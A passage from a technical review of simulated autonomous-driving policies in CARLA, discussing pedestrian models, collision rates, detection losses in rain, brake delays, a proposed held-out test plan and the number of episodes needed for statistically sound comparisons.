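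The same cars therefore looked much safer when the pedestrian behaved more like a person. This doesn't prove that they were safe. Each car had 80 runs with the human-like pedestrian, and no collisions in 80 runs is still compatible with a true rate of almost 4 per cent. The limit is really looser, because each simulated person crossed four times. The experiment also had one pedestrian, one car and nothing blocking the view. (It forms part of Wang (2026), *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, the doctoral thesis mentioned with the Shanghai crossings, so the two aren't separate evidence.)

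The soft-logic policy's collision rates of 3.0 and 5.8 per cent are therefore specific to the kind of pedestrian tested as well as the road. Both rates could fall with pedestrians who look before crossing, and the gap between them could shrink or grow.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues also showed that the choice of pedestrian affects how a car learns to drive. They looked for risky encounters among 100 simulated pedestrians by measuring the time between the car or pedestrian leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. This gap fell below 1.5 seconds for only eight of them, and not in every encounter. They then tuned the distance at which CARLA's car starts to brake, using three different sets of pedestrians.

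| Pedestrians used for tuning | Shortest time gap | Runs with hard braking | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setting) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| The risky human-like cases | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like cases | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| An exaggerated jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the jaywalker, who may dash out, freeze or run back, made the car overcautious. Tuning on random human-like pedestrians made it drive smoothly but left some close encounters. Tuning on the risky cases seems to give the best balance, but the comparison favours it because all four settings were tested on the same 100 people, including the eight whose encounters were used for tuning in the second row. Testing on a new sample of people would be fairer.

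A more recent model lets pedestrians run, hesitate or step back after they have started to cross. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, trained it with PPO in one CARLA town, where it received noisy estimates of the distances of nearby vehicles. In traffic that wasn't programmed to yield, vehicles hit it in 7.5 per cent of 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3 per cent for CARLA's own pedestrian. Real pedestrians are hit far less often than this, so the model improves on CARLA's script but doesn't give a realistic measure of risk.

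This experiment also measures the effect of a new place on its own, which is rare. On a map that was new to the pedestrian but had similar traffic, its collision rate rose from 7.5 to 9.5 per cent, while its success rate barely changed, from 82.3 to 82.1 per cent. Further training on the new map reduced the collision rate to 8.2 per cent. The pedestrian used no camera images, and Wang, Ebel and colleagues kept the weather and light fixed during training, so unfamiliar images can't explain the rise. A driving policy that depends on a camera would have to handle both the new layout and the new images.

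### Rain, cameras and real brakes

A small loss in detection could matter more than the choice of reward. The soft-logic policy collided in 3.0 per cent of its test episodes, and the ablated policy that hardly ever braked collided in about 95 per cent. Suppose rain makes the segmentation miss a share $m$ of pedestrians for the whole approach, and the car doesn't brake for them. Its collision rate would be roughly

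$$0.03\,(1-m) + 0.95\,m$$

If the network misses one pedestrian in 20, the rate rises to 7.6 per cent. Missing three in 100 would be enough to cancel the soft-logic policy's advantage over the risk-factor switch. The real effect might be smaller, because the ordinary image features could still reveal a person the segmentation missed.

Earlier results make such a loss plausible. In the original CARLA tests, vision failures in a new town with new weather halved the rule-based system's success. The switch's labels also missed most of the Audi images that a person considered unsafe, though vision wasn't the only cause.

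A real car may also behave differently from the simulated one. If its brakes take 0.3 seconds longer to respond, a car at 10 m/s travels an extra 3 metres. The soft-logic policy stopped only 3 to 4 metres short on average, so this delay could use up most of the gap. Designers can vary the brake delay, tyre grip and camera position during training so that the policy learns to leave more room. Li and colleagues tested a temporal-logic lane-change system on real hardware, but lane changes don't test pedestrian detection or emergency braking.

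### A test that would settle the question

Tests should check whether logic-derived weights lead to fewer collisions than well-chosen fixed weights on streets not used in training. All the policies should have the same network, inputs and amount of training. One fixed-weight policy should use the average of the weights that the rules produced in training, and another should use the best constants found by a search on separate validation scenes.

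Training should cover several towns, with and without hidden crossings. The test should then change one thing at a time before changing everything together.

| Test | Town | Weather and light | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | As in training | As in training | As in training |
| New place | Held out | As in training | As in training |
| New appearance | As in training | Heavy rain, low sun, night | As in training |
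| New behaviour | As in training | As in training | Held-out models |
| No matching rule | As in training | As in training | Running out between queued cars |
| All together | Held out | Held out | Held-out models and the queue scene |

Every test with more collisions than the familiar one should be repeated with perfect labels from the simulator. If the extra collisions disappear, segmentation errors caused them. If they remain, the policy or its other image features failed to transfer. Computing the rule weights during these drives would also show whether each rule held when it should have.

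The held-out pedestrians could come from the two human-like models, while training uses CARLA's scripts and the agents from *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, which learned evasive movements from 336 risky encounters on real streets. Neither human-like model is ready for a hidden crossing, since their tests didn't cover someone stepping out from behind a van. A third model, from *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025), may be easier to adapt because its simulated pedestrian chooses where to look and can fail to notice a car. Wang, Dogar and Markkula compared the pedestrian's behaviour with recordings from a real crossing without traffic lights.

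The number of episodes depends mainly on how small a difference the test has to detect. For true collision rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each policy needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 3 and 5 per cent, the calculation is

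$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0291+0.0475)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

| Collision rates | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 3% and 9% | 240 |
| 3% and 5% | 1,500 |
| 3% and 4% | 5,300 |

Asodia and colleagues used 100 episodes per policy in each setting. A test of that size would detect the difference between 3 and 5 per cent only about one time in nine. Each row of the test plan needs its own 1,500 episodes to support a separate conclusion.

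These figures compare two particular policies. Comparing two rewards takes several training runs for each, because the collision rate also varies between runs with the same reward. The next table again uses collision rates of 3 and 5 per cent and assumes, as before, a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs.

| Training runs per reward | Test episodes per run | Total per reward |
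|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | No number is enough | – |
| 10 | 1,285 | 12,850 |
| 20 | 135 | 2,700 |
| 40 | 48 | 1,920 |

Twenty runs would be a sensible choice. If an episode lasts 30 seconds, 2,700 episodes take about 22 hours of simulated driving, which several computers could share. Training 20 policies for each reward would probably take far more computation than testing them.

Showing that the advantage shrinks on new streets is even harder. Suppose the logic-weighted policy collides in 3 per cent of episodes on familiar streets and the fixed-weight policy in 5 per cent, but both collide in 5 per cent on new streets. Detecting the loss of that 2-point advantage takes about 3,400 episodes for each policy in each condition, before allowing for differences between training runs. A researcher with less computing time would do better to drop some rows of the test plan than to run them all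 with 100 episodes each.

The next tests should use real recordings from at least two cities, in good and bad weather. Several people, some judging from a pedestrian's point of view, could mark who is on the road and which crossings a vehicle hides. Their labels would give an error rate for each predicate in each kind of weather, and the simulator could then reproduce those errors. Recorded pedestrians can't react to a different car, so recordings test the perception and the rules much better than the policy.

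A closed track with a soft dummy could test the braking itself. Sixty runs without a collision would still be consistent with a true collision rate of about 5 per cent, but even a few runs could reveal a brake delay that uses up the whole stopping gap.
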